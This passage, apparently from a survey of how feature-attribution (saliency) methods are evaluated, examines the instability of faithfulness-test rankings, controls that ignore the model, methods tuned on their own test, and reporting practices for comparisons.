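For each method, both tests give the second image the higher score. But method B ranks highest on the first test, and method A ranks highest on the second.

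Stassin and colleagues compared rankings of methods using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of methods in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. They ran six faithfulness tests with black, white and two kinds of random replacement pixels. For the version of deletion that removes single pixels, τ between the rankings from two replacements was sometimes below 0.2. Only a version that removes whole patches was stable, with values above 0.85. The choice of replacement therefore matters a great deal to anyone using these tests to choose between methods.

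Rankings also change with the data. Gevaert and colleagues used the same network design for MNIST and FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures the same size as MNIST's images. Most methods clearly beat random attributions on MNIST, but on FashionMNIST the methods related to Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad did much worse than the others.

Duan and colleagues counted a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong agreement. They found it in 2 of 18 comparisons between networks, 5 of 18 between datasets, and none of the 9 between the two removal orders. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* compared three methods of explaining models that classify rows of a table, using 32 datasets. It concluded that the dataset seemed to affect the quality of explanations more than the model's accuracy did.

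Duan and colleagues responded by combining 26 rankings into one leaderboard, based on how often each method beats each other method. The leaderboard is useful for choosing a default, but less so for finding the best method for one particular model and dataset, because it averages over the differences that matter for that choice.

### Agreement between document tests

Saifullah and colleagues' results look more encouraging at first. Across eight datasets and four models, five faithfulness tests ranked the methods similarly. These were the area between the two removal curves, sufficiency, AOPC, faithfulness correlation, and faithfulness estimate, which correlates the attributions with the drops in output as features are removed. Sensitivity-n agreed moderately with these five. Monotonicity and infidelity did not correlate with any of the other tests.

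Those two results aren't evidence that monotonicity and infidelity measure a different kind of faithfulness, because a test that gives every method the same score can't correlate with anything. Most monotonicity results were 0, and nearly all the methods had almost the same infidelity.

The infidelity result is probably due to the version of the test that Saifullah and colleagues used. It compares the input with a noisy blank input, and Gevaert and colleagues describe it as a robust form of completeness. It mainly checks the total of an attribution, not how the credit is divided. Similarly, infidelity couldn't distinguish the Shapley attribution from the fixed mask when it removed all three features of the cow detector at once. The result is a good reason to avoid ranking methods with this version, but it doesn't count against versions that remove a few features at a time.

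The agreement among the other five tests also calls for caution. All five replace features with the same values, divide the input into the same groups and judge the result by the model's output. The attribution methods that need a baseline also used those values. Occlusion, which also replaces parts of the input, was among the best methods on these tests and the best overall. If the replacement values distort the model's output, they may bias all five tests in the same way.

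Saifullah and colleagues tried several replacement values for each of text, layout and images, and kept the one that lowered the model's accuracy least. They reasoned that every replacement removes information, so a larger drop probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. But a replacement that leaves some of the information in place also lowers accuracy less, so this procedure may favor replacements that remove less information.

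The explanations from high-scoring methods didn't agree either. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the model's raw attention weights scored best across all the criteria. For a network that sorts scanned documents into types, up to 80% of the features ranked most important by attention weights came from the image, while most of those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients came from the text. Someone deciding whether to drop the image input would reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these two methods they used.

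### Controls that ignore the model

Another way to evaluate a test is to give it attributions known to be uninformative. Stassin and colleagues compared nine real methods with three controls that don't use the model: a random map, the output of an edge detector, and a blob in the center of the image. They applied 14 tests to 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with two networks, and to 2,000 small images from CIFAR-10.

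A good faithfulness test should rank all three controls near the bottom, but no test did so for every network and dataset. Two deletion tests ranked the random map highly on ResNet-50, plausibly because scattered black pixels disrupt the whole image and lower the network's confidence even if those pixels are unimportant. The modified monotonicity test ranked the central blob first on one dataset and last on another.

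The edge detector and the blob scored poorly on randomization tests, but the random map scored well, as expected of tests that reward any change. The blob got the best possible result on robustness tests because it never changes.

Those results follow from what the two kinds of test measure. The faithfulness results are more serious, because a high faithfulness score is supposed to mean that the attribution identifies what the model uses.

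Controls also help us interpret the scores. A deletion area of 0.15 means little until we know whether a random map gets 0.16 or 0.50 on the same images. Gevaert and colleagues therefore test whether each method beats a random map by a statistically significant margin, and suggest that an edge detector would be a more demanding comparison.

### Training a method on its own test

Once a test becomes standard, researchers can design methods to score well on it. Møller and colleagues do this openly. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to produce heatmaps for it. For each training image, they choose k at random, keep the k highest-ranked pixels and replace the rest. They adjust the second network so that the classifier stays more confident in its original prediction. Repeating this over many values of k maximizes the area under the insertion curve.

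The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better.

| Classifier | Trained method | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

NEMt, an earlier method, also trains a second network. The new method scored best on three classifiers but came fifth on VGG16, so training on a test doesn't guarantee the best score. Møller and colleagues suggest this is because the second network predicts each heatmap in one pass, without trying changes to the image it is explaining.

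They also checked the method on three other tests:

- It had the best average robustness, with a score of 0.152 compared with 0.189 for the next method (lower is better).
- After randomization of the classifier, the rank correlation was between −0.10 and 0.18 on all four classifiers, which would count as a pass under the 0.2 rule.
- On ResNet50, replacing the top 16.8% of the pixels was enough, on average, to change the predicted class, compared with 24.2% for RISE.

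These checks are useful, but they are less independent than they look. The third check again removes pixels in ranked order and sets them to zero, which is one of the three replacements used in training. The central blob shows that an attribution can be robust without being faithful. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that the randomization result was predictable. The second network receives the image only through the classifier's internal features, so randomizing the classifier scrambles all of its input. Møller and colleagues did not report a localization test.

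One result suggests that the method learned more than how to exploit a particular replacement. When trained on ConvNeXt with random noise alone, it scored 0.465 on the standard test, which uses zeros and blurring. That is close to the 0.468 it scored when trained with all three replacements.

Optimizing a ranking also leaves the size of the attributions undetermined. Møller and colleagues state that their values show only the order of the features. A viewer who reads the brightness of such a heatmap as the size of each contribution is relying on a quantity that the training did not optimize.

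Tests sometimes play a less prominent part in a method's design. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) examines DiffIG, a version of Integrated Gradients that uses a diffusion model to choose the path from the baseline to the input. The paper reports that DiffIG's creators steered the path with predictors trained on the same insertion and deletion score they later used to evaluate the method. The steering seems to have contributed little, since in the creators' own experiments DiffIG kept 96% to 99% of its best score without it. Kavak and Wachinger attribute most of the gain to averaging over many paths, which needs no diffusion model.

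### What agreement across families adds

Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 methods on nine measures: five based on perturbation, three on localization, and the random logit test, which checks whether the attribution changes with the class. They used three collections of photographs and two networks. The table shows some of the averages. The first three methods ran only on ResNet-50, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the others.

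| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) | Similarity between classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
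| Integrated Gradients, generated path | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients, one random baseline | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 random baselines | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

Deconvolution, an older method related to Guided Backpropagation, shows why one family of tests isn't enough. It returns virtually the same heatmap for every class, so it can't explain why the network chose one class over another. The random logit test detects this flaw, but Deconvolution still does well on the pointing game and has a better deletion score than Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

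The method in the last row averages Integrated Gradients over 16 baselines, each an image of Gaussian noise. It ranked first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. This is stronger evidence than ranking first on seven variants of deletion would be, because a bad removal rule doesn't affect a localization test, and the random logit test doesn't depend on where people drew a box.

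The ranking leaves out the methods that ran only on ResNet-50, and Guided Grad-CAM scored higher than the winner on two of the seven measures, both localization tests. On one of those two, the winner led the next ranked method by only 0.8011 to 0.8001. The winner also used 16 paths of 100 steps each, while the single-path versions used 100 steps in total. With a single noise baseline, it still did slightly better than the generated path on three of the four measures in the table and about equally well on the fourth, faithfulness correlation, without needing a generative model.

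The five perturbation measures also all remove pixels by replacing them with the average color of the dataset, which for ImageNet is close to medium gray. The noise baselines are centered on medium gray too. In a linear model, averaging Integrated Gradients over many baselines gives the same attribution as using their mean as the baseline, wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of bᵢ), which is nearly the attribution that scores best on these measures. A black baseline measures each pixel's effect relative to black instead of gray, so part of its poor result may come from that mismatch.

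Even agreement between families of tests doesn't rule out an error that all of them tolerate or reward. Suppose a method computes the Shapley values for the cow detector, multiplies the cow's value by 0.7 and the others by 0.3 because people expect the animal to be highlighted, and then rescales the values to sum to 1. It returns (0.7, 0.3, 0).

| Test | Shapley (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Biased version (0.7, 0.3, 0) |
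|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Share inside a box around the cow (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Completeness | yes | yes |
| Null feature | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | no |

The biased version's ranking also depends on the model, changing from cow, pasture, sky to pasture, sky, cow with the random weights (0.2, 0.9, 0.7). It therefore does at least as well as the Shapley value on everything in the table except symmetry, which is hard to check in a trained network because no two pixels are known to be interchangeable. All four families of tests could similarly miss a preference for the center of the image or for animal shapes.

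### Comparing methods under one protocol

One can still argue that scores are useful for comparisons despite these problems. If two methods explain the same outputs of the same model, and one lowers the model's confidence faster under a stated removal rule, that is a real difference between the methods. Duan and colleagues found that rankings stay stable as a network continues training, which supports this argument.

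Methods that generate a path differ from ordinary Integrated Gradients in both the baseline and the route from it to the input. Kavak and Wachinger tested these changes separately. In one experiment, they kept the generated baseline but replaced the curved route with a straight line. For a diffusion model, the straight line was significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. For a second generative model, it was better in 10 and worse in 13, with no clear difference in the other 25.

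Next they gave each image a baseline generated for a different image. This improved the deletion score in all 12 settings. Whether or not deletion is a good measure of faithfulness, these results undermine the claim that a method's high score came from its curved path or its tailored baseline.

Gevaert and colleagues recommend a procedure for choosing a method. The user first runs a control and a small pilot study to select tests that are reasonably consistent and don't duplicate each other, then discards methods that fail the randomization test on the model in question. The user applies the selected tests to the remaining methods and compares the best methods in pairs, image by image. Gevaert and colleagues advise repeating the whole procedure for each new use, because the results on one dataset may not hold on another.

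For other people to interpret or repeat such a comparison, the researchers must report at least the following:

- the intended use of the attributions, and the definition of importance that the test applies;
- the model, the dataset, how they selected the inputs, and whether the attribution explains a raw score or a probability;
- each method's baseline, layer, treatment of negative values and computing budget, and whether anyone used the test to design or tune it;
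- the removal rule, the order and size of the removals and the stopping point, or the marked region, or the similarity measure and cut-off;
- the scores of controls that ignore the model;
- the spread of scores across inputs, the share of inputs on which each method wins, and which differences are statistically significant.

Ranks alone can mislead because they don't show whether differences are statistically significant. Saifullah and colleagues ranked KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from samples, above Integrated Gradients on the completeness test, but the difference was not significant.
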